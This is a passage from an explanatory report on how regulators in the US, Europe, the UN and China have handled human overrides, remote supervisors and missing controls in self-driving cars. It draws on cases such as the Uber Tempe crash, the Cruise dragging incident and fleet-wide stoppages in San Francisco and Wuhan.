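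Attention monitoring is the most direct way to raise *p*. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put a second person back in each car and installed a camera system that chimed if the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Seven of Vasquez's glances in the last three minutes had lasted at least 3 seconds, so such a system would probably have chimed more than once before Herzberg stepped into the car's path. A supervisor who received the reports might have dealt with the habit weeks earlier.

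There is less evidence on how many crashes these cameras prevent. Uber also corrected its software and limited testing to 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so we can't tell from its later record what effect the cameras had. Liang and colleagues found that visual attention strongly predicts delayed responses, but they classed the evidence as still emerging and noted that cameras work less well in poor lighting or when their view is blocked. It is also hard to tell from camera footage whether someone facing the road is paying attention to it.

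Even so, the case for monitoring is strong wherever safety depends on a person. After a fatal crash in Florida in 2016, in which the driver had relied too heavily on partial automation, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to develop better ways of sensing whether drivers were engaged. The operator's attention failed in Tempe, and a rule that requires a steering wheel but no check on attention would not address that failure. Monitoring is harder to apply to private owners than to employees, because owners have no supervisor to read the reports and may resent the alerts.

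### The moral crumple zone

The NTSB does not decide who is legally to blame, so that fell to Arizona's prosecutors, who charged the person in the driver's seat. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes the danger that a person with limited control over an automated system will absorb the blame and so protect the system, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish posted the first version of the paper in April 2016, nearly two years before Herzberg's death.

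One of her main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and let cooling water escape, but the control room had no direct display of the water level. The operators misread the indirect signs, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. The press blamed human error, and the operators did make the accident worse, but managers had also ignored recurring faults and designers had built a control room without the information the operators needed.

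The Tempe prosecution partly fits this pattern. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023). Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber. One prosecutor told the court that "the defendant had one job and one job only," which was to watch the road.

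Vasquez had more control than the operators at Three Mile Island, though. She could have seen Herzberg by looking up, and she had a working brake. The law journal's article raises the question of whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation, but an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds, which is short but enough to act. Vasquez's explanation also changed. She told investigators that she had been using Uber's tablet, but the tablet's data contradicted this. Her lawyers later said that she was reading a work messaging program on a company phone while the show played on another phone. If they were right, her employer was more responsible for the distraction, but she still was not watching the road.

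The concept fits better when applied to those the prosecutors left out. The NTSB found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of protection against complacency contributed to the crash. Uber, not Vasquez, had chosen to remove the second operator, switch off Volvo's emergency braking and delay its own. Her lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber put her in the car alone. That probably goes too far, since many operators worked alone without killing anyone, but the company had made her lapse much more dangerous than it needed to be.

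Uber faced some consequences. It quickly settled with Herzberg's family, and Arizona suspended its testing. The criminal blame that fell on Vasquez was therefore partly deserved but incomplete, a milder result than the one Elish describes.

Her prosecution also came too late to correct the fault. When Uber resumed testing, 21 months before prosecutors charged her, it had already removed the one-second delay and allowed its software to brake hard even when a crash was unavoidable. The case may have persuaded other safety drivers to put their phones away, but it could not have improved the braking software, because she had no say in its design.

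## 2014–2026: European and UN rules move the override from the driver to a supervisor

Arizona could let Uber test a car under the state's own rules, but most European countries had joined the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a 1968 treaty that sets common traffic rules so that people can drive abroad. Article 8 requires every moving vehicle to have a driver who is able to control it at all times, but it doesn't specify any device for doing so.

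The duty of control caused problems well before driverless cars. When a car brakes by itself to avoid a collision, its driver is arguably not in control. GlobalAutoRegs' *1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic* (2013), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, records that the carmakers' association OICA proposed new wording because of such doubts about driver-assistance systems.

### The override enters the treaty

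The Convention's members agreed an amendment in 2014, which took effect in March 2016. Under it, an automated system was compatible with the duty of control if it met the UN's technical regulations for vehicles, or if the driver could override it or switch it off. *Vienna Conventions from 1968 are still at the core of automated driving*, from CLEPA, the European association of car-parts suppliers, calls the change a breakthrough because it let vehicles take over driving tasks.

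A system could thus satisfy the treaty either by meeting the UN regulations or by having an override. The amendment also kept the requirement for a driver, so it covered cars that drive themselves on a motorway with somebody at the wheel, but not empty cars.

In 2017, Germany amended its Road Traffic Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz (StVG)* (1909), to require that drivers of Level 3 cars be able to override or deactivate the automated system at any time. Drivers may turn their attention away from the traffic, but they must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when obvious circumstances show that it is no longer fit to drive. Drivers who are looking away are poorly placed to notice those circumstances. The system must signal with "sufficient" time for the driver to take over, but the Act does not specify a number of seconds.

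There is little evidence from German roads on whether these handovers are safe. Mercedes-Benz and BMW won approval for Level 3 systems but announced in early 2026 that they would drop them, citing high costs and low demand, according to *Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), a paper by the German parliament's research service.

### Article 34 bis removes the need for a driver

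Under a second amendment, Article 34 bis, the driver requirement "is deemed to be satisfied" while a vehicle uses an ADS that complies with technical regulations and with domestic law on its operation (UK government, 2021). The reasons, according to a United Nations memorandum, were that such systems could make roads safer and that countries wanted a consistent way to allow them on conditions each found acceptable. The new definitions appear in the consolidated Convention of July 14, 2022 (Overheid.nl, 2022).

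Article 34 bis lets each country decide whether to require a device, a supervisor or a particular level of safety. Its effect is limited to that country's territory, so Germany's permission for a driverless car does not make the car lawful in France.

### Germany's technical supervisor

Germany had already allowed Level 4 vehicles in approved areas under its Autonomous Driving Act, which took effect on July 28, 2021, as the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2021) reports. The government explained in its bill to the Deutscher Bundestag that EU vehicle law offered no route for such vehicles at the time, because it always assumed a driver with full control of the vehicle.

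The *German Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024), a set of slides from the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport, summarises Germany's approach as no driver, no remote driving, and technical supervision in line with the Vienna Convention. Germany therefore seems to have kept a human involved partly to comply with that treaty, which still required a driver in 2021. That is a respectable legal reason, but it doesn't show that supervision prevents crashes.

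The Act defines the technical supervisor as a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle while it is operating and approve its manoeuvres. The vehicle must be able to drive without anyone intervening and without the supervisor watching it constantly.

| Situation | Vehicle | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing would mean breaking a traffic rule | Stops itself, proposes a manoeuvre and sends data about the scene | Approves the manoeuvre if the data allow a judgement and it would not endanger traffic |
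| The software cannot handle a situation for some other reason | Asks for a manoeuvre in good time and carries it out itself | Specifies the manoeuvre |
| The supervisor specifies a manoeuvre that would endanger somebody | Rejects it and stops itself | Cannot force the manoeuvre |
| The vehicle signals that someone should deactivate it | Stops itself once deactivated | Deactivates it immediately |
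| The radio link fails or an intruder gains access to it | Stops itself | May be unable to act |

Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane beside a solid white line. The car stops, proposes crossing the line and sends its data to the supervisor, who decides whether it may go. If the supervisor approves, the car steers itself. Each of the stops in the table is a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as a standstill in the safest place possible with the hazard lights on. The supervisor must then contact the passengers without delay.

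Passengers can deactivate the system too, so German law still requires a control in the cabin, but only one that makes the car stop itself. This largely answers Google's 2015 objection to in-cabin controls. A passenger in a German Level 4 car can choose a bad moment to stop but cannot control how the car stops, and the car rejects a supervisor's dangerous instructions. Both limits reduce *C*, the harm that a control adds.

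They do little to raise *p*, the chance that the human acts in time, when the software fails to recognise an emergency. The supervisor's duty to deactivate the car begins when the car signals the need. In Tempe that signal would have come too late for a supervisor to save Elaine Herzberg. For such cases German law relies on the vehicle's own accident-avoidance system and on the authority that approves the vehicle. The supervisor is mainly useful for getting stranded cars moving and looking after the people in them.

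Regulators could at least measure how well that works. The vehicle's keeper must store the time of every approved manoeuvre and every deactivation, the commands sent from outside, and the delay and bandwidth of the connection. The keeper must also save data on crashes and near-crashes, whether or not a human stepped in, though a near-crash that the software never registered could still go unrecorded.

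The authorities can also hold the supervisor responsible, and they may collect that person's name and qualifications. Victims' claims do not depend on this, because the vehicle's keeper remains liable whoever was at fault. Bitkom, the digital industry's association, asks Germany in *Rechtsrahmen für autonomes Fahren zukunftsfest gestalten* (2026) to let a company fill the supervisor's role, with tasks clearly assigned among its staff, so that fleets can grow more easily.

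The proposal serves the industry's interests, but there is a good argument for it. An employee who approves a manoeuvre based on data the car selected could easily become what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, a person blamed for a failure they had little control over, while the company decides how many cars each employee handles. But if the whole company shares the duty, there is a danger that no one in it will take responsibility. Germany could make the company responsible and still record which employee handled each request.

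These rules have had little testing in practice. The parliamentary researchers found that neither Level 3 nor Level 4 systems had reached German roads in significant numbers by May 2026. Germany has meanwhile relaxed its position on remote driving, which a separate ordinance has allowed since 2025.

### The EU makes the supervisor optional

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) created an EU-wide approval for driverless systems in vehicles that serve a defined area or a fixed route, or that park themselves. The manufacturer's safety concept may include a "remote intervention operator". If it does, the vehicle needs cameras that show the operator the cabin and the surroundings, and a way for passengers to call. The operator may confirm a manoeuvre the vehicle has proposed or request a stop, but may not drive the vehicle.

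The main requirement is a level of performance. The vehicle must be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning it must not be more dangerous overall than a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. The Commission considers these systems too complex to assess by physical tests alone, so manufacturers must also document how they manage safety and report on performance after approval.

One device remains compulsory, since passengers must have a means of asking the vehicle to stop. In a stop of this kind the system should normally brake at no more than 4 m/s² and look for the safest place. From 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, the shortest stop at that rate is

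*13.9² ÷ (2 × 4) ≈ 24 metres.*

The same stop would take about 11 metres at the 0.92 g of braking that police measured for the Volvo in Tempe. The button therefore lets a passenger end a worrying ride, while the software still handles emergency braking.

The regulation also allows a vehicle with both a manual and a fully automated mode to switch between them only when it is standing still. Nobody has to look up from a phone and regain control at 100 km/h, so the takeover times measured in the experiments no longer matter. But the software must cope with everything until the vehicle has stopped.

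These rules have applied to few vehicles, since the exemptions that make driverless vehicles possible cover at most 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) made unlimited numbers possible only for automated valet parking, at up to 30 km/h, and added tests of whether people inside and outside the car can override or deactivate the system.

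The limit may not be the main obstacle. In an exchange between a member of the European Parliament and a commissioner, the Commission took the view that the limit of 1,500 far exceeded current deployment (Bonte and Tzitzikostas, 2026, *Authorisation of self-driving vehicles in the European Union*). Few member states had traffic rules that allowed such vehicles.

### Britain defines self-driving by the absence of a watcher

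Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle travels autonomously only if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it with a view to immediate intervention. A manufacturer therefore cannot call a car self-driving if it relies on a person to watch and take the wheel, as the car in Tempe did. The Act also requires the government to set safety principles aimed at making these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

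Under the Act, some cars will need a "user-in-charge", who must sit in a position to drive and respond when the car asks for a takeover. Until then, this person is immune from prosecution for the way the car drives. If a car has no user-in-charge, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. The Act follows the reasoning of the Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which concluded that someone who is not driving should not be held responsible for the driving. Uber's car in Tempe needed Rafaela Vasquez to watch the road, so British law would not have classed it as self-driving. In 2025 the government said it expected to bring the Act fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

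### The UN rule asks for a competent and careful driver's performance

On June 24, 2026, the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first global rules for automated driving, in two versions. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that use type approval and recognise one another's approvals. The other version, a global technical regulation, also suits countries that rely on self-certification, such as the United States.

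The draft required an ADS to be free from unreasonable safety risk and to perform at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. This standard is probably stricter than the EU's comparison with manually driven vehicles, since ordinary traffic includes drunk and exhausted drivers.

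Under the UN rules, only some automated driving systems need a person as a "fallback user", according to *The UN GTR for ADS* by AUTOCRYPT, a vehicle-security company. These systems must check that the user is ready before handing over control, and must bring the vehicle to a safe state if the user does not respond. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the Forum also amended about 90 existing regulations so that they can apply to vehicles without traditional controls. US regulators were still working through their equivalent standards.

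It is hard to prove that software drives as well as a competent and careful person. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told the Forum in March that the rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring after sale than on strict pass-or-fail tests. That is sensible for software that meets endless variations of traffic, but authorities need the staff and expertise to challenge a safety case. If they lack either, the document could reassure people without making them safer, as easily as an unused brake pedal could. The FIA, the international motoring federation, welcomes the rules as a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and warns against treating them as definitive proof of the technology.

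Regulation No. 185 was not yet in force in early December 2026. UN News expected it to take effect in about a month, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation will enter into force at the end of January 2027, which fits the date in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

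The global technical regulation does not bind manufacturers until countries put it into their own law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each signatory should begin that process but may decline if it gives its reasons in writing. The United States could find the regulation awkward to adopt, because federal law requires objective standards and a safety case requires much judgement.

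The UN text is least developed on the people who have taken over part of the driver's role. It refers to remote functions 19 times but defines only remote termination, according to a proposal, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, to add separate definitions of remote monitoring, assistance and intervention. Work on this continued in October, when NHTSA sent the UN working group a list of potential chapters that included remote assistance and operational oversight (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

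## 2018–2026: remote staff take over the work of stopping and rescuing driverless cars

California started to regulate remote staff in 2018. Its DMV first allowed companies to test and deploy cars with nobody at the wheel on April 2 of that year, two weeks after the Tempe crash, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

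The DMV required a communication link in place of the test driver. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), an updated text of those rules, required a company testing cars without a driver to certify that each car had a link that reported its location and status to a remote operator and let the operator talk to the passengers. The company also had to monitor the car and the link continuously and train its remote operators. For public service after testing, the company needed a link to the remote operator, "if any".

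California did not require remote operators to be able to stop a driverless car. The California Code of Regulations defines a remote operator as someone who watches the car and can speak to its occupants, and who "may also" be able to drive it or bring it to a minimal risk condition. The state thus left emergencies to the software. It asked companies to describe how a car would stop after a failure and, where practicable, move clear of the traffic lanes, a request that seemed sensible in 2018.

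### How remote assistance works

Waymo programs its cars to treat a junction where the traffic lights have lost power as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a remote assistant a request to confirm that choice. The assistant looks at what the car has sent and answers, and the software then controls when the car pulls out and how it steers. An assistant can also give a car a new goal or tell it to fall back to a minimal risk condition.

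A remote driver, who drives the car in real time, needs continuous video with very little delay. If the connection drops halfway through a turn, the car needs some other way to stop.

A car with remote assistance loses only advice when its connection drops, so it can in principle keep driving until it meets a problem it cannot solve, and then find a safe place to stop. Its designers may instead program it to stop as soon as the connection drops. If hundreds of cars programmed this way lose the same connection, they will all stop together.

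### The Cruise car that moved again

On the night of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car started braking a quarter of a second before hitting her at 18.6 mph. It ran over her and stopped, then set off again about a twentieth of a second later and dragged her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph.

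These figures come from a root-cause analysis by the engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise (2024) released with a law firm's report on its dealings with regulators. According to its recall notice to NHTSA, Cruise had designed its cars to pull out of traffic after some collisions and stay put after others, depending partly on where the impact was. Exponent found that the software had misjudged the pedestrian's position and classified the collision as a side impact, so the car began to pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was allowed to stop, but a mislabelled lane edge on its map led the software to reject the spot.

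The software never recognized that someone was under the car. The car stopped because her body resisted its movement until one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others', which the software treated as a fault. Otherwise the car might have dragged her up to 100 feet, according to *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), an analysis by a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University.

Cruise's remote staff in Arizona had almost no chance to help. They connected within five seconds of the impact, when the car was already pulling over. If one of them had then taken 2.72 seconds to react, the average for drivers in the takeover experiments, a stop command would have gone out nearly 8 seconds after the impact, and the car stopped by itself at 8.8 seconds.

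Koopman argues that the car should at least have needed a remote assistant's permission before it moved again. This would have been a much better use of a human, because a stationary car gives the assistant time to look, and the pedestrian's legs were visible on a side camera throughout. In the earlier formula, *p* would have been fairly high, and *C*, the harm that the control adds, would have been mostly a lane blocked for some minutes.

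The crash also shows that pulling over when in doubt can be dangerous. A minimal risk condition need not carry the least possible risk, and its definition does not cover the risk of reaching it. A regulator who checked only whether Cruise's cars could leave the traffic lanes after a problem would have approved the manoeuvre that dragged the pedestrian.

Cruise commissioned the investigation, which is a reason for some caution about its findings. Smith (2024), a legal scholar, noted that the law firm's clients included General Motors and that the firm's report does not cover that company's internal discussions. But Exponent's conclusion about the second movement was unfavorable to its client. It found that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating. Exponent's view of the first collision was more favorable to Cruise, since it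 thought a human driver would probably not have avoided it. Koopman gives more weight to Exponent's finding that the car could have avoided the pedestrian altogether by braking as soon as she landed in its lane.

Regulators were slow to act because they did not know what had happened. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company briefed officials the next day. At the briefings, employees played a video, in several cases over a poor internet connection, and did not mention the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit 22 days after the crash, on October 24. Cruise never got it back, and General Motors later closed the robotaxi service.

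### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across much of San Francisco, creating a different problem for Waymo's remote assistants. Mijares Torres (2025) reported in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* that cars stopped mid-ride and that videos showed several standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

The cars could handle dark traffic lights. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) states that they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But so many cars sent requests for confirmation at once that the requests piled up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion. The power cut also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), so some cars may have had trouble connecting to remote staff.

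The California State Assembly counted 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. City dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get cars moved, and on one of those calls the dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes. The mayor eventually contacted Waymo's chief executive personally to demand that the company take its cars off the streets.

Some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking other robotaxis. According to a commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is hard for staff who handle each car as a separate case. An assistant could answer one car's question correctly, but that car would remain stuck if the car ahead was still waiting in the queue for help.

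Waymo ended the disruption by telling its fleet to pull over and park, then bringing the cars back to their depots in waves, Smart Cities Dive reported. In January 2026 it was sending the whole fleet an update with more information about regional power cuts, presumably so that the cars would send fewer requests for help.

### How many cars one person can look after

Reducing the number of requests was probably a better remedy than hiring more staff. To take invented figures, suppose that 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours and that an answer takes a minute. About eight requests arrive each minute, and 12 assistants can deal with them comfortably. Now suppose that a power cut makes each car ask every 15 minutes. At first, requests arrive at a rate of

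*1,000 ÷ 15 ≈ 67 a minute,*

while the staff still clear 12. After five minutes more than 200 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait about 20 minutes. Twice as many assistants would clear only 24 requests a minute.

A ratio of staff to cars that works on an ordinary day is therefore a poor guide to how staff will cope in an emergency, when many cars need help for the same reason. California's 2024 law to help police and firefighters deal with driverless cars limits how long companies may keep an official waiting for an answer, rather than setting a ratio. A time limit is easier to check and leaves companies free to choose between more staff and better software. To find out whether staff could cope with an emergency, a regulator would still have to test them with a sudden surge of requests.

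### A fleet stops in Wuhan

On the evening of March 31, 2026, between 80 and 100 cars run by Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the technology company Baidu, stopped on main roads in Wuhan, China, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese technology news report published a hundred days later. The cars had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform, which triggered what the report calls a minimal-risk strategy and made them stop where they were. Other drivers could not avoid some of them, and there were several rear-end collisions.

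The Wuhan cars had lost a connection but still had working sensors, so they should have been able to leave the road. Stopping in the lane may be right for a single car that can no longer detect its surroundings, but it was much more dangerous when a whole fleet did it at once on urban expressways. Designers of a fleet stop would need to decide where the cars should go as well as how quickly they should halt.

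By July, China had begun authorising robotaxis again after a suspension of several months, but Baidu's service in Wuhan was still closed (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). In June, Chinese officials finished drafting a mandatory national standard that addresses the fault. Under the draft, when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, the car's own system must handle the situation and may not leave it to remote staff. This is a requirement on the software's performance, and it would probably have helped more in Wuhan than any additional human control.

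San Francisco had another mass stoppage on July 4. According to Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026), Waymo cars idling in holiday traffic ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. Remote staff can't drive or advise a car with an empty battery, so someone has to retrieve it in person. Waymo operated in 15 American cities by August, according to the Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026), and each new city adds cars that can fail together.

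### Passengers' buttons

Passengers in the Wuhan cars had an SOS button and a telephone on the back-seat screen, but neither brought effective help. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours before traffic police came. Others could not open the doors or were afraid to step out into heavy traffic, according to *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026), a post on the website Oddity Central. These passengers needed someone to answer their calls and a safe way out, and a stop button would not have helped because their cars had already stopped.

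California's 2018 rules also relied on passengers talking to remote staff. The extra certifications for driverless cars in public service included a voice link to any remote operator, but no stop button. Waymo's minivans had a pull-over button anyway. Since the Cruise crash, even pulling over looks less harmless, because the passenger doesn't know what the car may have to drive over or around to reach the kerb.

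Google warned in 2015 that passengers would override the software wrongly, but California's records contain little evidence to settle whether they do. From 2026, companies there must report system failures, hard braking during tests, and cars that a person had to retrieve or drive away. These reports would not normally include a ride that a passenger ended for no good reason.

The misuse that the California State Assembly describes came from people outside the car. In 2023, activists placed traffic cones on the hoods of driverless cars to immobilise them. The software was right to treat an object on the hood with caution, but this meant that any passer-by could stop a car. Making a stop control easier to use in an emergency usually makes it easier to abuse as well.

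### What police and firefighters can demand

Driverless cars had been obstructing emergency crews for years before the power cut. The state legislature responded with *California AB 1777 (Autonomous vehicles)* (2024), and the DMV adopted detailed regulations on April 28, 2026. The duties towards emergency services took effect on July 1, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

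| Subject | 2018 rules | 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching the company | A telephone number for a remote operator | A dedicated line and a voice link in the car, each answered within 30 seconds |
| Stopping a car remotely | Optional | Remote staff must be able to immobilise it |
| Clearing an emergency area | No specific duty | The company must direct its cars to leave or avoid the area within two minutes of a request |
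| Penalties for the company | Suspension or loss of its permit | Also limits on fleet size, area, hours, speed or weather |

A further change lets police issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) gives the start date as July 1. The Assembly's paper gives January 1, which appears to be wrong, because the statute delayed the notices until the DMV had issued its regulations. The police notice carries no fixed penalty. An officer leaves it in the car, and the company must pass it on to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought somebody was in danger.

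The 30-second limit suits a car stopped in front of a fire station. A car moving at 25 mph covers about 1,100 feet in that time, so the rule will not help anyone the car is about to hit. The rule would have outlawed the 53-minute hold in December 2025, but it would not have shortened the queue of requests from the cars themselves, because it applies only to calls from officials.

The new reports on stranded cars have a similar gap. The DMV counts a vehicle as immobilised only if someone has to retrieve it or drive it, either in person or remotely. Many of the Waymo cars that stalled in the power cut eventually received an answer and drove on, so most of those 1,593 stops would probably not have counted.

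The law also gives police and firefighters access to a car's override system, if it has one, so they can move the car themselves. This use is a better argument for a steering wheel than most that regulators heard in 2015. A firefighter standing beside a stalled car is already paying attention and usually has more than a few seconds to act. If the car has no wheel, the firefighter depends on the remote staff and their connection, or on a tow truck.

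The 2026 rules require remote assistants to have training and a driving licence, but the DMV told the Assembly that it will accept a foreign licence, so a company may employ them abroad. Federal regulators were stricter with Zoox, requiring its remote operators to work in the United States. Location may not matter much for safety compared with the delay on the connection and the number of cars waiting.

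In July 2026 NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers about "a clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other emergency crews, Carrier Management reported. Zoox then recalled its 105 vehicles for a software update because they might not detect heavy smoke.

California's wider choice of penalties may prove more useful than the telephone line. In August 2023, after Cruise's cars had blocked emergency crews and one had collided with a fire engine, the DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet. It had to rely on persuasion because the law allowed it only to suspend or revoke Cruise's permit. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the power to impose limits on fleet size.

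In November 2026, California's DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways after its cars had driven into construction zones, according to *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every city it serves. A remote assistant can guide one car out of a construction zone, but the order kept the whole fleet off the type of road where the fault had appeared, while still letting Waymo carry passengers on city streets.

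## 2018–2026: US regulators exempt cars without controls and propose to drop the brake pedal

Waymo adapts ordinary cars and leaves their steering wheels and pedals in place, so it did not need an exemption from the federal standards to run its service. Its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, said in January 2025 that the cars keep human controls because federal certification requires them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Robotaxis without a brake pedal or mirrors?* (2025). A company that wanted to leave the controls out could apply to NHTSA for an exemption, wait for the agency to rewrite its standards, or certify the car anyway and argue about it later, as Amazon's subsidiary Zoox did.

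### The applications before Zoox

In January 2018, General Motors (GM) applied for an exemption for a version of the Chevrolet Bolt that its subsidiary Cruise had developed without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA did not publish the application for public comment until March 2019, and GM withdrew it in 2020 before the agency had decided.

In the same year, Nuro won the first exemption, for a delivery vehicle called the R2, according to techyes (2024). The R2 is too small to hold a human operator, so nobody could have used an in-cabin control. NHTSA regulates low-speed vehicles like the R2 under a separate standard, No. 500, which does not require a brake pedal, so Nuro did not need an exemption from that requirement.

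GM tried again in 2022 with the Cruise Origin, a passenger vehicle built from scratch without a steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA had not decided by October 2023, when one of Cruise's Bolts dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. GM shelved the Origin in July 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty about its design, and planned to put Cruise's software in a new Bolt with ordinary controls.

NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) gives two reasons why such reviews took so long. Applicants often left out information the agency needed, and the agency tried to write one set of conditions for the whole life of a vehicle whose software would keep changing. GM's applications raised both problems, since NHTSA had to judge how a car would behave years later.

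Meanwhile, NHTSA had begun to change the standards themselves, an effort that its *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Modernization of FMVSS No. 102* (2026) traces to a request for comments in February 2018. The resulting final rule, published on March 30, 2022, covered only protection in a crash. It adapted definitions that had assumed a steering wheel and excused vehicles that carry no people from the standards that protect occupants. It also introduced the legal definition of "manually operated driving controls" on which all the later proposals depend.

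After the 2022 rule, a car without a steering wheel no longer breached federal standards, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. NHTSA confirmed to the trade press that the standards had never required an accelerator pedal, according to *DOT ready to put the brakes on brake pedal requirement* (Cannon, 2026). The brake pedal was therefore the only one of the three controls drivers use most that was still required.

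### Zoox certifies a car without a pedal

On June 30, 2022, Zoox put a label on its robotaxi certifying that the vehicle met every applicable standard. The robotaxi has no driving controls, can drive in either direction, and seats its passengers facing each other. In a letter to NHTSA that November, Zoox (2022) explained that it had tested the vehicle against 20 standards using the agency's procedures as written and against four more with minor adjustments. For three others, it had devised its own way of applying the controls and otherwise followed the procedure.

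Zoox's legal argument resembled the one Google had made in 2015. Federal law defines a safety standard as a minimum standard of performance, so Zoox interpreted any clause that seemed to require particular hardware according to its safety purpose. Like Google, it cited the 1999 decision on Toyota's hybrid. By that reasoning, a car that stops quickly enough satisfies the braking standard whether or not it has a pedal.

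This is a strong argument for changing the standard, and NHTSA has since accepted much of it, but it was a weak reading of the existing text. The agency had told Google in 2016 that it could not interpret away the words "foot control". NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Zoox, Inc* notes that the agency repeated this position in December 2020 and that Zoox publicly disagreed a month later. In its 2022 crash-protection rule, NHTSA also warned that a company would probably need further rule changes, or an exemption, before it could build a car for sale that only software could drive. Zoox therefore knew, when it certified the robotaxi, that NHTSA thought the company could not do so.

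In the Special Order, dated September 6, 2022, NHTSA made 20 requests, which Zoox had to answer under oath or risk fines of up to $24,423 a day. The agency asked who or what Zoox considered to be the driver, and how it had decided which end of the vehicle was the front. It also asked about windshield wipers. Zoox had said on Twitter that it didn't need them because "Zoox isn't a car", but later certified the vehicle as a passenger car.

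NHTSA opened a formal investigation of 64 Zoox vehicles in March 2023. In its closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2025), the agency called Zoox "an outlier in the industry" because it had certified the vehicles itself when it could have sought an exemption.

### What the inspectors could measure

In 2024 three NHTSA employees inspected two vehicles at a Zoox facility in Las Vegas. Their December report listed apparent breaches of eight standards. The vehicles lacked a brake pedal, rear-view mirrors, windshield wipers and a defogger, among other things. The public learned of the report in March 2025, after The Washington Post obtained it from state officials.

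The windshields were also made of the wrong type of glass. Only a driver needs the missing mirrors, but the right glass also protects passengers, who can be thrown against the windshield whoever is driving. A company that decides for itself which rules still serve a purpose can overlook one that does. Michael Brooks, who runs the Center for Auto Safety, called the glass "a big screwup" and wondered what else a crash test might reveal.

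Matthew Wansley, a law professor who studies automated vehicles, pointed out that the findings did not show that the robotaxi was unsafe and had no bearing on how well its software drove. The inspectors were checking the car against equipment standards, which do not test whether software notices a pedestrian. The investigation lasted nearly two and a half years and mainly confirmed that the car had no brake pedal.

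Phil Koopman thought Zoox had planned to "get on the road and ask forgiveness later". The tactic seems to have worked fairly well, since Zoox was carrying employees and guests on public roads in California and Nevada while the investigation continued. California requires automated vehicles to comply with the federal standards, so Wansley could not see how the state could let Zoox keep testing without an exemption. The state's DMV replied that the federal review was still open.

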